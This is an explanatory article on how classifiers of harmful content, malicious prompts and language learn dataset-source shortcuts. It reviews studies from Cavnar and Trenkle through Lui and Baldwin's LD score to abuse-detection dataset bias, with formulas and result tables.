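# Removing source and domain shortcuts from classifiers of harmful content and misuse

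## How a classifier can learn where a text came from

A text classifier is a program that labels a piece of text, for example as "spam" or "not spam". Social media companies use classifiers to find abuse in users' posts, and companies that run large language models use them to catch malicious prompts and requests for dangerous help. Developers usually collect texts that people have labelled and run a training algorithm that searches for properties that predict the labels, rather than writing rules by hand.

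Some of those properties relate to harm. Others are traces of where the developers found the text, such as a forum's formatting, a dataset's stock phrases, or wording typical of the language model that wrote the examples. A classifier that relies on these traces scores well on new texts from the same sources but can fail on texts from elsewhere. Researchers have worked on removing these traces since at least 2011, first in programs that identify the language of a text and later in detectors of harmful content, where removal has proved harder.

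### Features

A feature is any property of a text that the classifier receives as a number. In the bag-of-words scheme, each word in the vocabulary is a feature, and its number shows whether the word occurs in the text, or how often. The scheme ignores word order. *An Extensive Empirical Study of Feature Selection Metrics for Text Classification* (Forman, 2003) gives the word "free" as a feature that helps identify spam. A collection often contains more than ten times as many distinct words as documents, so developers score each word by how well it predicts the label and keep only the highest-scoring words.

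Newer classifiers build on language models, which turn a text into long lists of numbers called activations. No one chooses what these numbers represent. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) fits a logistic regression to the activations from a model's last layer at the end of the user's message. The regression multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the products, and converts the sum into a probability that the prompt is malicious. Researchers call a small classifier like this a probe. A developer can read a bag-of-words classifier's list of selected words and notice the name of a forum, but a probe has no such list, because a single activation usually helps encode many unrelated things.

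### How the label and the source become correlated

Harmful texts are rare, and even in ordinary topic classification the target class is small. The 229 problems in Forman's benchmark average one positive document for every 31 negatives. A team that labelled a random sample of posts would spend most of its annotation budget on harmless ones, so teams instead search a platform for particular terms, write the attacks themselves, or have a language model write them. Yin and Zubiaga (2021), in *Towards generalisable hate speech detection*, list fifteen datasets of hate speech and other offensive language, nine of which draw on Twitter in whole or in part.

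Benign texts often come from different sources than malicious ones. Fomin assembled 105,000 prompts and other texts from 18 existing datasets. The malicious datasets include AdvBench, a list of plainly harmful requests, and the benign ones include emails from the energy company Enron. After Fomin merged two datasets with the same set-up, 17 remained, of which six were wholly malicious, five wholly benign and only six mixed.

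A source whose texts are all benign is the extreme case. If every email in the training data is benign, then a greeting, a signature block or a "Subject:" line predicts "benign" without error, and nothing in training favors features that reflect what the text asks for over features that identify the source. The classifier may then miss a malicious instruction hidden in an email, which is one of the main things a detector of malicious prompts is meant to catch. A source with only a few texts of the other class creates nearly the same problem. One of Fomin's mixed datasets is 95.3% malicious, so labeling every text from it "malicious" would be correct 95.3% of the time.

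A shortcut feature predicts the label in the training data only because of how people gathered the data. Torralba and Efros (2011), in *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, give the example of a boat classifier. Nearly all photographs of boats show water, so the classifier may learn to detect water. To learn to detect the boat itself, it needs many photographs of rivers, lakes and seas without boats. Similarly, a classifier for abuse or malicious prompts would need many harmless texts from the same sources as the harmful ones.

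*Separating Shortcut Transition from Cross-Family OOD Failure in a Minimal Model* (Li, 2026) calculates how strongly a shortcut must correlate with the label before a trained classifier relies on it over the true signal, in a setting small enough to solve exactly. The classifier receives two yes-or-no inputs. The true signal matches the label with probability (1 + γ)/2, and the shortcut matches it with probability (1 + ρ)/2, where γ is the same everywhere and ρ varies from one group of data to another. Logistic regression follows the shortcut alone once the average ρ in the training data exceeds γ.

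Li's simulation sets γ at 0.55 and the training ρ at 0.80, so the true signal is right 77.5% of the time and the shortcut 90%, and training picks the shortcut. On new data with ρ = 0.70, the shortcut is right 85% of the time, which is still better than the true signal. On new data with ρ = −0.30, it is right 35% of the time, which is worse than chance. The exact threshold will not carry over to real classifiers, which have thousands of features whose errors depend on one another. But the simulation shows that a classifier can switch to a shortcut with no visible drop in accuracy until the correlation weakens or reverses in new data.

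### Source, domain and two other faults

The source of a text is the dataset, platform or generator it came from. Its domain is the kind of text it is, in topic, register and format. Twitter and Facebook are two sources of roughly one domain, short public posts. Researchers use these terms differently. Torralba and Efros treat all their image datasets as attempts to represent a single domain, the visual world. Lui and Baldwin (2011), in *Cross-domain Feature Selection for Language Identification*, call each of their five datasets a domain: legal texts, web pages, Wikipedia articles, Reuters news stories and translated strings from Debian software. When each kind of text comes from only one dataset, source and domain nearly coincide, and researchers cannot tell from those data whether a feature reflects the source or the domain.

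The difference between domain and source matters when deciding which features to remove, because a text's domain can carry real information about harm, while the line breaks that a dataset's software inserted do not. For example, a question about growing bacteria is more likely to be a dangerous request than a question about growing tomatoes, regardless of who collected them.

A source shortcut also differs from bias against words for social groups, and either can occur without the other. The builders of C4, a large collection of web text, filtered out documents using a list of "bad words". *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) reports that this filter was more likely to remove documents that mention some identities, such as "lesbian" and "gay", than documents that mention others. A word list is not trained on labelled texts, so it cannot learn a source shortcut. Conversely, *A Decade's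 Battle on Dataset Bias* (Liu and He, 2024) points out that a dataset of indoor furniture is mostly free of social bias but extremely unrepresentative of the world. A single feature can also produce both faults. If the harmful texts come from a forum that attacks one group, the name of that group becomes a shortcut, and the classifier will then flag harmless posts by the group's members.

A classifier with a source shortcut fails on texts that nobody has altered to evade it. Deliberate evasion is a different problem. Yin and Zubiaga describe people who disguise the spelling of slurs or use ordinary words such as "Skype" and "banana" as code for them. Fixing one problem may not help with the other, so Fomin treats attacks tailored to a defence separately from a change of source.

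### Information gain

Choosing features requires a number for how well a word predicts a label, and a common choice is information gain. It starts from entropy, which measures uncertainty about a label Y in bits:

H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y)

Two equally common classes give 1 bit, the uncertainty of a coin toss. Suppose someone now checks whether the word t occurs in the text. The uncertainty that remains, H(Y|t), is the entropy among texts that contain the word and the entropy among texts that lack it, averaged in proportion to how many texts fall on each side. Information gain is the drop:

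IG(t; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|t)

With two equal classes, a word that is equally common in both leaves the uncertainty unchanged and scores 0 bits, while a word that occurs in every harmful text and no benign one removes all the uncertainty and scores 1 bit. Most words score somewhere in between. If a word occurs in 900 of 1,000 harmful texts and 100 of 1,000 benign ones, then 90% of the texts with the word are harmful, as are 10% of the texts without it. The entropy is 0.469 bits in both groups, so the information gain is 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits.

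The word would score the same 0.531 bits whether it was a threat or "Reply", left over from the web pages of the forum that supplied most of the harmful texts, because the calculation doesn't depend on why the word occurs where it does. The formula also works for any label. If Y is replaced with the source of each text, the formula gives the word's information gain about the source, and a leftover button label from one forum should score higher than a threat that appears on many. Lui and Baldwin based their language identification method on this. Their LD score subtracts a feature's information gain about the domain from its information gain about the language.

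### Two ways of testing

Most classifiers output a score, and their operators choose a threshold above which a text counts as harmful. The AUC measures performance without fixing the threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful text scores above a randomly chosen benign one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The false-positive rate, which is the share of benign texts that the classifier flags, does depend on the threshold. Even a low rate matters when harm is rare. Among a million texts of which 1,000 are harmful, a classifier that catches 90% of the harmful ones at a false-positive rate of 1% flags 900 harmful texts and 9,990 benign ones. Accuracy can also be misleading when harm is rare. If one text in 32 is harmful, a program that labels every text harmless is right 97% of the time.

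Whatever the measure, the result depends on which texts the developers hold back for the test. In cross-validation, they pool all their datasets, shuffle the texts and split them into, say, five parts. They train on four parts, test on the fifth, and repeat until they have tested on every part. Each source then has texts in both the training and test sets. "Reply" is as good a predictor in the test as it was in training, so a classifier that uses it gets a better score. Yin and Zubiaga point out that this method assumes training texts, test texts and future texts all come from the same distribution.

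The leave-one-dataset-out test (LODO) splits the data by dataset. With datasets D₁ to D_K, the developers train on all of them except Dᵢ, test on Dᵢ, and repeat this for each i. A trace that identifies one of the training datasets should not predict the label in a dataset from elsewhere, so a classifier that relied on it loses accuracy. Cross-validation cannot reveal that loss, however many texts it uses. For a probe on Llama-3.1-8B, an open language model from Meta, Fomin reports an AUC of 0.996 under cross-validation and 0.912 under LODO. This means the probe ranks a benign text above a harmful one in about 4 of every 1,000 pairs under cross-validation, and in about 88 under LODO. The official test sets did not reveal the problem either. The AUC on them was 0.997, because they come from the same datasets as the training texts.

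A left-out dataset that is wholly harmful contains no benign text to compare with, so LODO can't give it an AUC of its own. Fomin therefore pools the predictions for all the left-out datasets, which means comparing scores from 17 slightly different classifiers. A drop in performance under LODO also doesn't prove that the classifier used a shortcut. The left-out dataset may contain a kind of attack that no other dataset covers, or its annotators may have labelled similar text differently, as Torralba and Efros found with images that one labeller tags "grass" and another "lawn". LODO can also miss a shortcut that several datasets share, for instance because all the benign ones are tidy, well-spelled questions.

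### The source-recognition test

A more direct check for traces is to train a classifier to predict the source. Torralba and Efros introduced this test in 2011 as a game called "Name That Dataset". They trained a linear classifier on 1,000 images from each of twelve computer-vision datasets and tested it on 300 new images from each. It identified the correct dataset 39% of the time, compared with 8% for random guessing, and its accuracy was still rising as they added training images.

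This was partly to be expected, since some of the datasets had more pictures of city streets and others more of single objects. So they repeated the test on cropped pictures of cars from five datasets, and the classifier still identified the right dataset 61% of the time, against 20% for guessing. One dataset tended to show cars from the side, and another tended to show racing cars. They also measured how much such differences hurt performance. Classifiers that had to find images containing a car had a mean average precision (a measure of how well they rank such images above the rest) of 53.4% on the dataset they were trained on and 27.5% on the others.

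Dataset builders spent the following decade making their collections larger and more varied, but this did not make it harder to tell which dataset an image came from. Liu and He trained a modern neural network on a million images from each of three web-scale datasets, and it identified the source of new images with 84.7% accuracy, compared with 33.3% for guessing. A network with only 7,000 parameters reached 72.4%. As a control, they drew several fake "datasets" at random from a single real one. The network could then only memorise individual images, and with more images it could no longer do that. The accuracy on the real datasets therefore reflects differences between them and is not explained by the size of the network.

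*Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training* (Mansour and Heckel, 2024) applied the test to text collections used to train language models. Some of these differ in domain, so it is no surprise that a classifier was 98.25% accurate at distinguishing scientific papers, computer code, Wikipedia, a question-and-answer site and two collections of web pages. C4, FineWeb and RefinedWeb are a more telling comparison because their domain is nearly constant. All three consist of ordinary web pages from the same public archive, Common Crawl, cleaned in similar ways. The classifier still identified the right collection 74.8% of the time, against 33.3% for guessing. On C4 and FineWeb alone it reached 88%, while two machine-learning researchers who had studied samples of both reached 63%, which suggests that people checking a dataset by eye would miss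 most of what the classifier uses.

Mansour and Heckel then tried to find the traces by taking things away, again with C4 and FineWeb, where guessing gives 50%:

| What the classifier received | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original texts | 87.4% |
| Texts reworded by a language model, sentence by sentence, with the format kept | 83.2% |
| Original wording, with line breaks, lists and similar formatting stripped out | 72.4% |
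| Texts reworded by a language model with instructions to avoid formatting | 66.0% |
| Word counts only | 63.5% |

Formatting accounts for much of the signal that reveals a text's source, and no single step removes all of that signal. Deleting a few telltale words from a training set is therefore unlikely to be enough. Rewriting every text with one language model does not solve the problem either. Language models also leave traces of their own. In another experiment, a classifier distinguished GPT-4o's answers from those of a small Qwen model with 97.4% accuracy. A developer who has one model write the harmful examples and takes the benign ones from elsewhere therefore risks introducing a new shortcut.

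High accuracy in this test shows that traces of the source exist, but not that a classifier trained to detect harm relies on them, since training may have found better features. In Li's terms, the test doesn't show whether ρ exceeds γ. But when most sources are wholly harmful or wholly benign, the traces are about as predictive as a feature can be. For the datasets in Fomin's benchmark, a classifier identified the source correctly 96.6% of the time.

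## Language identification, 1994 to 2012: subtracting the domain from the language

A language identifier is a program that detects which language a text is written in. Search engines, translation services and teams that collect training data for language models all need one, because most later processing depends on the language. For years, many researchers considered the problem solved. The survey *Automatic Language Identification in Texts* (Jauhiainen, Lui and colleagues, 2018) links this belief to near-perfect results on long documents in a handful of languages.

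The most cited early result is from *N-Gram-Based Text Categorization* (Cavnar and Trenkle, 1994). Their program cuts a text into n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive characters. With a blank written as "_", the word TEXT contains the 2-grams _T, TE, EX, XT and T_. The program ranks the text's n-grams by frequency and compares each rank with the rank of the same n-gram in a sample of each language. It then adds up the differences for each language and picks the language with the smallest total. Cavnar and Trenkle tested it on 3,478 messages in eight languages from Usenet, an early system of online discussion groups. It misidentified seven, for an accuracy of 99.8%.

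The training samples came from Usenet too, and each group was about one country or culture. Most of the French messages came from a group about France, so a program could have scored well by recognising the subject rather than the language. Cavnar and Trenkle deleted the message headers so that the program could not rely on the name of the group. They also noticed that roughly the 300 most frequent n-grams in a text depend on its language, while less frequent ones depend increasingly on its subject. In a second experiment, the same program sorted messages from five computing groups by subject and placed up to 80% of a group's messages correctly.

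Dunning (1998), in *Finding Structure in Text, Genome and Other Symbolic Sequences*, cited that second experiment as a warning. He argued that if each language in the data has its own subject matter, it is hard to tell whether a classifier is identifying the language or the subject. He avoided the problem by using documents that existed in both English and Spanish, so the subject gave no clue to the language. After training on 50,000 bytes, his classifier was right about 92% of the time on strings of 20 bytes and about 99.9% of the time on strings of 500. Language is therefore easy to recognise without help from the subject, at least for two languages. But few languages have large collections of translated text.

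Baldwin and Lui (2010), in *Language Identification*, called it a misconception that language identification was a solved task. Their best classifiers reached 98.7% accuracy on government documents in 10 languages but only 86.9% on Wikipedia pages in 67 languages, where the documents were shorter and some languages had very little training text. They used cross-validation within each dataset, so these figures do not measure accuracy on text from a new source.

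### More training data, lower accuracy

Lui and Baldwin measured that in 2011 with their five datasets of legal texts, web pages, Wikipedia articles, Reuters news and Debian software strings. They split each dataset in half, one half for training and one for testing. Their classifier was multinomial naive Bayes, which estimates from the training texts how often each n-gram t occurs in each language l. For a new document D, it picks the language with the highest value of

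P(l) × ∏ P(t|l)^n(t,D)

where P(l) is the language's share of the training documents and n(t,D) is the number of times t occurs in D. The method is "naive" because it treats every n-gram as independent of the others.

A classifier trained on Reuters news identified the language of other Reuters articles with an accuracy of 0.973. When Lui and Baldwin trained it on all five datasets together, Reuters included, its accuracy on the same articles fell to 0.576. Researchers call this negative transfer: adding training data from other domains makes a classifier worse. The other three datasets they tested on also suffered, though less. (They never tested on the web pages, because a program had assigned the language labels there.)

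The drop probably has several causes. The datasets cover different languages, 89 in the Debian strings but only 13 in Reuters and 10 in the web pages, so traces of a dataset also help to predict the language. Software strings often contain placeholders such as "%s", and if a language occurs only in the Debian data, "%s" will look like a feature of that language. Reuters articles are also short and make up only about 4% of the pooled text, so for any language that Reuters shares with the other datasets, the estimates of P(t|l) mostly describe legal texts, web pages or software. Finally, the pooled classifier has to choose among 97 languages instead of 13, which is harder even without any shortcut. The fall from 0.973 to 0.576 therefore overstates the damage from domain traces alone, and comparing classifiers that all train on the pooled data is a fairer test of any remedy.

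### The LD score step by step

The remedy was to choose n-grams that indicate the language but not the domain. Lui and Baldwin started from byte n-grams. Computers store text as bytes, and in the common UTF-8 encoding a plain English letter takes one byte while a Chinese character usually takes three. A program can process bytes without finding where words begin, which matters for Chinese, Japanese and Thai because they are written without spaces between words.

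The number of possible n-grams grows 256-fold with each added byte, and computing information gain for all of them would take too long. So for each n, Lui and Baldwin kept only the 15,000 n-grams that occur in the most documents. They had found that n-grams that occur in few documents tend to have low scores.

For each remaining n-gram they calculated its information gain about the language, with 97 possible languages, and its information gain about the domain, with five possible domains. When they plotted one against the other, the n-grams fell into two groups. In one group, the more an n-gram revealed about the language, the more it revealed about the domain. In the other, information about the language was largely independent of information about the domain. Lui and Baldwin wanted the second group, and they found it by subtraction:

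LD_all(t) = IG_lang(t) − IG_domain(t)

To illustrate the effect, suppose a collection contains 1,000 English texts (900 news texts and 100 software messages) and 1,000 French texts (100 news texts and 900 software messages). In both domains, the sequence "the" occurs in 90% of the English texts and 10% of the French ones. A news agency's tag occurs in every news text and in no software message.

| Feature | IG about language | IG about domain | LD score |
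|---|---|---|---|
| "the" | 0.531 | 0.320 | 0.211 |
| News agency's tag | 0.531 | 1.000 | −0.469 |

Information gain about language would rank the two features equally, while the LD score ranks "the" far higher. But "the" also loses more than half of its score, although it has nothing to do with news. Most English texts in the collection are news, so any good sign of English is also a fair sign of news. The method only works if languages appear in more than one domain. If all the English texts were news and all the French ones were software messages, every feature's information gain about language would equal its information gain about domain, and every LD score would be zero.

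A single ranking also works badly for rare languages. Imagine an n-gram that occurs in every text of one language and in no other text. If that language supplies 30% of the collection, the n-gram has an information gain of 0.881 bits. If the language supplies 1%, the gain is only 0.081 bits, although the n-gram identifies its language just as perfectly. The highest-ranked features therefore tend to belong to common languages. Lui and Baldwin's second version of the score asks a yes-or-no question about each language l separately:

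LD_bin(t|l) = IG_lang(t|l) − IG_domain(t)

Here IG_lang(t|l) is the information gain about whether the text is in language l. They took the same number of highest-scoring n-grams for each language and merged the lists.

For the final system, they tried n-grams of up to nine bytes and between 100 and 800 features per language, and settled on n-grams of one to four bytes and 300 features per language. For 97 languages, that could have produced 29,100 features, but the lists overlapped so much that merging them left 7,480. One likely reason for the overlap is that the domain term is the same for every language, so an n-gram that reveals little about the domain has an advantage in all 97 lists.

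### What the subtraction gained and lost

In the first comparison, Lui and Baldwin used only 2-grams, of which their data contained 57,160. They reported each selection method at the number of features that worked best for it. The accuracies, worked out from their reported differences, were:

| Test data | Trained on same dataset, all 2-grams | Trained on all five, all 2-grams | Trained on all five, information gain per language | Trained on all five, LD_bin |
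|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal texts | 0.985 | 0.931 | 0.970 | 0.993 |
| Debian strings | 0.963 | 0.817 | 0.866 | 0.944 |
| Reuters news | 0.973 | 0.576 | 0.705 | 0.986 |
| Wikipedia | 0.935 | 0.739 | 0.669 | 0.918 |

The last two columns compare classifiers that chose among the same 97 languages, learned from the same texts, and used a few thousand features picked language by language. The main difference is that only one subtracts the domain term. Feature selection without the subtraction recovered about a third of the accuracy lost on Reuters and made the result on Wikipedia worse. Subtracting the term raised accuracy on Reuters to 0.986, above that of the classifier trained on Reuters alone with every 2-gram.

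Lui and Baldwin also trained on one dataset at a time and tested on each of the others, counting only languages that both datasets contained. LD_bin was more accurate than using all 2-grams in eight of the 16 combinations and less accurate in the other eight, but the gains were larger than the losses. For instance, accuracy rose from 0.561 to 0.968 when they trained on Wikipedia and tested on Reuters. The largest loss was from 0.937 to 0.879, when they trained on the Debian strings and tested on Wikipedia.

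They hypothesize that the losses occur because LD_bin selects features that work across all five domains and removes others that predict language well only for a particular pair of domains. Removing those features lowers accuracy when a developer trains on one domain of the pair and tests on the other. A developer who doesn't know where future texts will come from can't count on such a match, so a loss of a few points may be worth accepting to avoid a loss of 40.

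Lui and Baldwin selected the features using the training halves of all five datasets, which weakens these results as evidence about unseen data. Even when a classifier was trained only on Wikipedia and tested on Reuters, Reuters articles had helped determine which 2-grams it could use.

### Tests on new datasets

The cleaner evidence comes from the three datasets that Baldwin and Lui built in 2010, which were not used to select the features. Lui and Baldwin compared LD_bin with the older practice of keeping each language's most frequent n-grams. Both versions used naive Bayes trained on the same five pooled datasets, with 300 n-grams of one to five bytes per language.

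| Test data | Most frequent n-grams | LD_bin | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government documents, 10 languages | 0.971 | 0.987 | +0.016 |
| Online news, 60 languages | 0.688 | 0.899 | +0.211 |
| Wikipedia from 2008, 67 languages | 0.770 | 0.909 | +0.139 |

On the online news, the share of documents assigned the wrong language fell from 31.2% to 10.1%. The gain on the government documents was small because they were long texts in ten Western European languages, which left few errors to correct.

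However, LD_bin uses information gain and subtracts the domain term, while selection by frequency does neither, so these three results cannot show how much each change contributed. The earlier table isolates the effect of the subtraction, but on datasets that had influenced the choice of features. The two experiments support each other, but neither is conclusive alone. The new datasets also differ from the training data more in source than in domain, since the training data already contained Wikipedia pages, news and official documents.

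Lui and Baldwin (2012) describe *langid.py*, a free tool with a ready-trained classifier for 97 languages, based on the LD method and the same five training datasets. They tested it on seven datasets, including medical documents and two collections of Twitter messages, and compared it with other tools that users could run without training them first. Two of these were LangDetect, which was trained on Wikipedia without feature selection, and CLD, the language identifier in Google's Chromium browser.

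| Test data | langid.py | LangDetect | CLD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government documents | 0.987 | 0.992 | 0.983 |
| Online news | 0.904 | 0.818 | 0.732 |
| Wikipedia | 0.913 | 0.867 | 0.831 |
| Medical documents | 0.934 | 0.114 | 0.978 |
| European Parliament | 0.992 | 0.993 | 0.982 |
| Twitter, six languages | 0.941 | 0.925 | 0.860 |
| Twitter, five languages | 0.886 | 0.848 | 0.766 |

A fourth tool, TextCat, which implements Cavnar and Trenkle's method, was less accurate than langid.py on every dataset, by 4.6 to 57.2 percentage points.

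Twitter messages are the hardest test of the method because the training data contained nothing similar and the messages average about 100 bytes, while most training documents have thousands. On the six-language collection, langid.py scored within the 0.92 to 0.98 range that other researchers had reported for a system tuned to short messages. That collection may be somewhat easy because its builders used a language identifier to help label it.

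The medical documents are full of XML markup, which the LD score should exclude as domain-specific, and langid.py handled them well. CLD did better still, and Lui and Baldwin think this is because it was probably tuned for web pages. LangDetect labelled most of the medical documents as Polish. Lui and Baldwin suspect that it stops reading too early, so its score of 0.114 is weak evidence about feature selection. The table shows that langid.py performs well across domains, but not how much of that is due to the LD score, because the tools also differ in their training data, their algorithms and the number of languages they cover.

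### Why it works for languages

English news, software messages and tweets all contain "the", "and" and "ing", because writers cannot easily avoid these sequences, whatever their subject. When Lui and Baldwin discarded the n-grams specific to a domain, they still had thousands that distinguish languages across domains.

Jauhiainen and colleagues distinguish language identification from most other text classification because a language exists independently of any dataset, while the labels in most other tasks belong to a particular one. A reader can recognise English in a biomedical journal, a newspaper or a microblog post, but the subject labels that Reuters gives its news stories make no sense for the abstract of a biomedical paper. It is much less clear that harmful texts share features across domains, as English texts share the word "the".

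The method also needs training texts from several domains in each language, and for most languages these do not exist. Ortiz Suarez, Burchell and colleagues (2026), in *CommonLID*, point out that identifiers covering more than a few hundred languages must rely mostly on religious text, such as translations of the Bible. They cite evidence that one such identifier, GlotLID, is biased towards selecting religious text when run on mixed web pages. If all the training text in a language is religious, no calculation on that text can separate words common in the language from words common only in scripture.

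For *CommonLID*, Ortiz Suarez and colleagues had native speakers label lines of web text in 109 language varieties, then tested eight popular identifiers on these and on five other test sets. No identifier did well across all domains, and they conclude that language identification is far from solved. *DIVERS-Bench* (2025) likewise reports that recent identifiers work well on clean text but struggle with noisy, informal and mixed-language text. *CommonLID* still used langid.py to remove stray English lines from its data, but had to exempt five languages, including Irish and Nigerian Pidgin, because the filter flagged too many lines in those languages as English.

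### National varieties of one language

Varieties of a single language are harder to tell apart because they share nearly all of their common letter sequences. European and Brazilian Portuguese differ in some spellings, grammar and vocabulary (a bus is an "autocarro" in Lisbon and an "ônibus" in São Paulo), but a short text may contain none of these differences, and place names are often an easier clue. *Enhancing Portuguese Variety Identification with Cross-Domain Approaches* (Sousa, Almeida et al., 2025) cites a 2014 study of French in which classifiers scored above 95% while relying on names and topics. If a text mentioned "Cameroun", they labelled it Cameroonian French.

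The LD score would probably not remove such names. "Lisboa" is likely to be more common in newspapers, court rulings, tweets and novels from Portugal than in those from Brazil. It would score well because it would strongly indicate the variety but not the domain. The shortcut comes from what people in each country write about, and it recurs in every domain, as "the" does in English.

Sousa and colleagues therefore removed names and topics by masking. They first assembled 7.3 million documents from six domains: journalism, literature, law, politics, the web and social media. They inferred each document's variety from its origin, such as the newspaper's country, the author's nationality or a web address ending in .pt or .br. Researchers call these silver labels because no one has checked them individually. Every domain contains both varieties, but within a domain the two usually come from different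 sources. The European political speeches come from the European Parliament and the Brazilian ones from the Brazilian Senate, so a classifier could easily learn "senador" as a sign of Brazilian Portuguese.

To check the labels, three linguists read 300 of the documents. Their majority verdict agreed with the silver label 86% of the time, counting "undetermined" as agreement. At least one linguist chose "undetermined" for 42% of the social media posts but only 4% of the news articles, so many short posts may contain little that a classifier can use except a shortcut.

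The masking replaced some words in the training texts with general labels. One program recognised names and replaced them with labels such as LOCATION, and another recognised parts of speech and replaced other words with labels such as NOUN. Sousa and colleagues varied the probability of each kind of replacement separately, from 0% to 100% in steps of 20 percentage points. They left the validation and test texts unmasked because users would give the finished classifier ordinary text.

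To choose the masking probabilities, they trained on 8,000 documents from one domain, tested on the other five, and repeated this for each domain. They then trained two final classifiers on all six domains in equal proportions: a naive Bayes classifier with n-grams, like Lui and Baldwin's, and a 334-million-parameter version of BERT, a neural language model. Moderate masking helped slightly in the cross-domain tests, while heavy masking by part of speech hurt. One would expect this if nouns such as "autocarro" provide real information about the variety as well as misleading information about the topic.

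The best settings for the n-gram classifier were 60% for names and 20% for parts of speech, while those for BERT were 0% for names and 60% for parts of speech. The BERT result suggests that names were not the whole problem, although masking by part of speech may also have covered many names.

Sousa and colleagues then tested the classifiers on two collections that people had labelled or translated by hand. They reported F1 scores, which combine the share of a classifier's labels that are correct with the share of each variety's texts that it finds. One collection, FRMT, contains 5,226 texts, with the same content translated into both varieties. As with Dunning's parallel English and Spanish documents, a classifier can't use the subject to tell the two apart. If it relies on a place name, it will give both translations the same label and get one wrong. The n-gram classifier without masking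 scored 46.95%, about what guessing would give. Masking raised its score by about 13 percentage points and BERT's by about 10, to 77.25%.

Masking also helped both classifiers on the other collection, DSL-TL, but less, and BERT reached 84.97%. Sousa and colleagues trace most of the difference to a part of FRMT that its builders filled with names of people and places. The large gain on FRMT therefore comes from texts that expose this shortcut, and the smaller gain on DSL-TL is probably closer to what a user would see on ordinary text.

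Earlier studies had found that masking reduced accuracy. According to Sousa and colleagues, those studies masked every word of the chosen kinds and tested only on the domains used for training. A place name is still a reliable clue when the test and training domains are the same, so removing it can only look harmful.

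## Abuse detection, 2018 to 2021: high scores that did not survive a change of dataset

By 2018, the best published classifiers of hate speech on Twitter had F1 scores above 93% when their training and test tweets came from the same dataset, but they did much worse on other data. *Hate Speech Detection is Not as Easy as You May Think* (Arango, Pérez and Poblete, 2019) cites several early results. One team's models scored under 10% on Wikipedia comments and on posts from Formspring, a question-and-answer site. Gröndahl and colleagues tested another team's classifier on two other collections of tweets, where it scored 33% and 47%. They concluded that a classifier's design matters less than the type of data and the labelling criteria.

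All of these classifiers were trained on the same data, which Zeerak Waseem and Dirk Hovy published in 2016. They searched Twitter for terms likely to turn up hate speech and labelled about 16,900 tweets as racist, sexist or neither. They released only the tweets' ID numbers, so later researchers had to download the tweets themselves and could not recover those that had since disappeared. The size of "the Waseem data" therefore differs from study to study.

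### Football words as signs of abuse

Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer (2019), in *Detection of Abusive Language*, asked why scores on the Waseem data were so high. They distinguished explicit abuse, which contains abusive words, from implicit abuse, which works through sarcasm, jokes or stereotypes. They estimated how much of each a dataset contained by counting the abusive posts with at least one word from a list of abusive words. They then reduced the labels in each of six datasets to "abuse" and "no abuse" and ran the same simple classifier, FastText, on each dataset.

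No team had built its dataset by pure random sampling, because only 0.1% to 3% of tweets are abusive. Some teams started with a random sample and then raised the share of abuse, for instance by adding posts from users whom Wikipedia had blocked for personal attacks. Others collected posts using search terms or Facebook pages on topics that attract abuse. Wiegand and colleagues call the first method boosted random sampling and the second biased sampling.

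| Dataset | Platform | Sampling | Posts | Abusive | Abuse that is explicit | F1, same dataset | Average F1, other five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaggle | Wikipedia | boosted random | 312,737 | 9.6% | 76.9% | 88.2 | 69.7 |
| Founta | Twitter | boosted random | 59,357 | 14.1% | 75.9% | 87.3 | 69.4 |
| Razavi | various | boosted random | 1,525 | 31.9% | 64.7% | 83.3 | 65.6 |
| Warner | various | biased | 3,438 | 14.3% | 51.3% | 71.8 | 54.9 |
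| Waseem | Twitter | biased | 16,165 | 35.3% | 44.4% | 80.5 | 58.4 |
| Kumar | Facebook | biased | 15,000 | 58.1% | 32.7% | 70.4 | 62.6 |

The scores are macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for abusive and harmless posts. If 14% of posts are abusive, a classifier that labels every post harmless scores about 46, so one that scores in the fifties has learned very little.

In within-dataset tests, the classifier scored almost nine points higher on the Waseem data than on the Warner data, even though less than half of the abuse in the Waseem data is explicit and the explicit share is larger in the Warner data. One would expect the score to fall as the share of explicit abuse falls, since swear words are easy to learn.

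To find out what the classifier might be using, Wiegand and colleagues ranked words by pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares how often posts with a given word w are abusive with how often posts in general are:

PMI(w, abuse) = log₂ [ P(abuse|w) / P(abuse) ]

A word that is equally common in abusive and harmless posts has a PMI of 0. In the Waseem data, where 35.3% of tweets are abusive, a word that occurs only in abusive tweets scores log₂(1/0.353), or 1.50 bits. Unlike information gain, PMI does not give frequent words a higher score when the share of abusive tweets is the same. A word that occurs in three tweets, all abusive, scores the same as one that occurs in three hundred, all abusive, so a high rank can be due to chance.

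For the Founta data, the top ten words were all swear words, slurs or insults. For the Waseem data, the top four were "commentator", "comedian", "football" and "announcer", and "sport" came eighth. The football words were very frequent, so their ranking was not a fluke. The search had brought in many tweets about whether women should commentate on football, and a large share of them were sexist. Both datasets come from Twitter, so a difference between platforms can't explain the contrast.

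The other two datasets with biased sampling had similar problems. In the Warner data, "CBS" and "Hollywood" were among the best predictors of abuse because of the antisemitic claim that Jews control the American media. In the Kumar data, common Arabic names predicted abuse.

Wiegand and colleagues tested whether the classifier relied on such words by training FastText on the Waseem data and running it on 500 new tweets, drawn at random from those that mention "football" or "sport". It labelled 70% of them abusive. The researchers read the tweets and found that at most 5% were, so at least 325 of the roughly 350 flags were wrong. Because the sample was chosen to contain the suspect words, it cannot be used to estimate the false-positive rate on Twitter as a whole. But it is unusually clean evidence of a shortcut, since the training and test tweets came from the same platform and the people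 who checked the tweets applied one definition of abuse throughout.

They also removed 25 words that seemed to have nothing to do with abuse, chosen from the 100 with the highest PMI, and repeated the cross-validation on the Waseem data. F1 fell from 80.5 to 74.7. In a separate run they removed the 17 search terms that Waseem and Hovy had used, and F1 fell to 76.3. Among those terms, "WomenAgainstFeminism" had predicted abuse and "gamergate" had predicted its absence.

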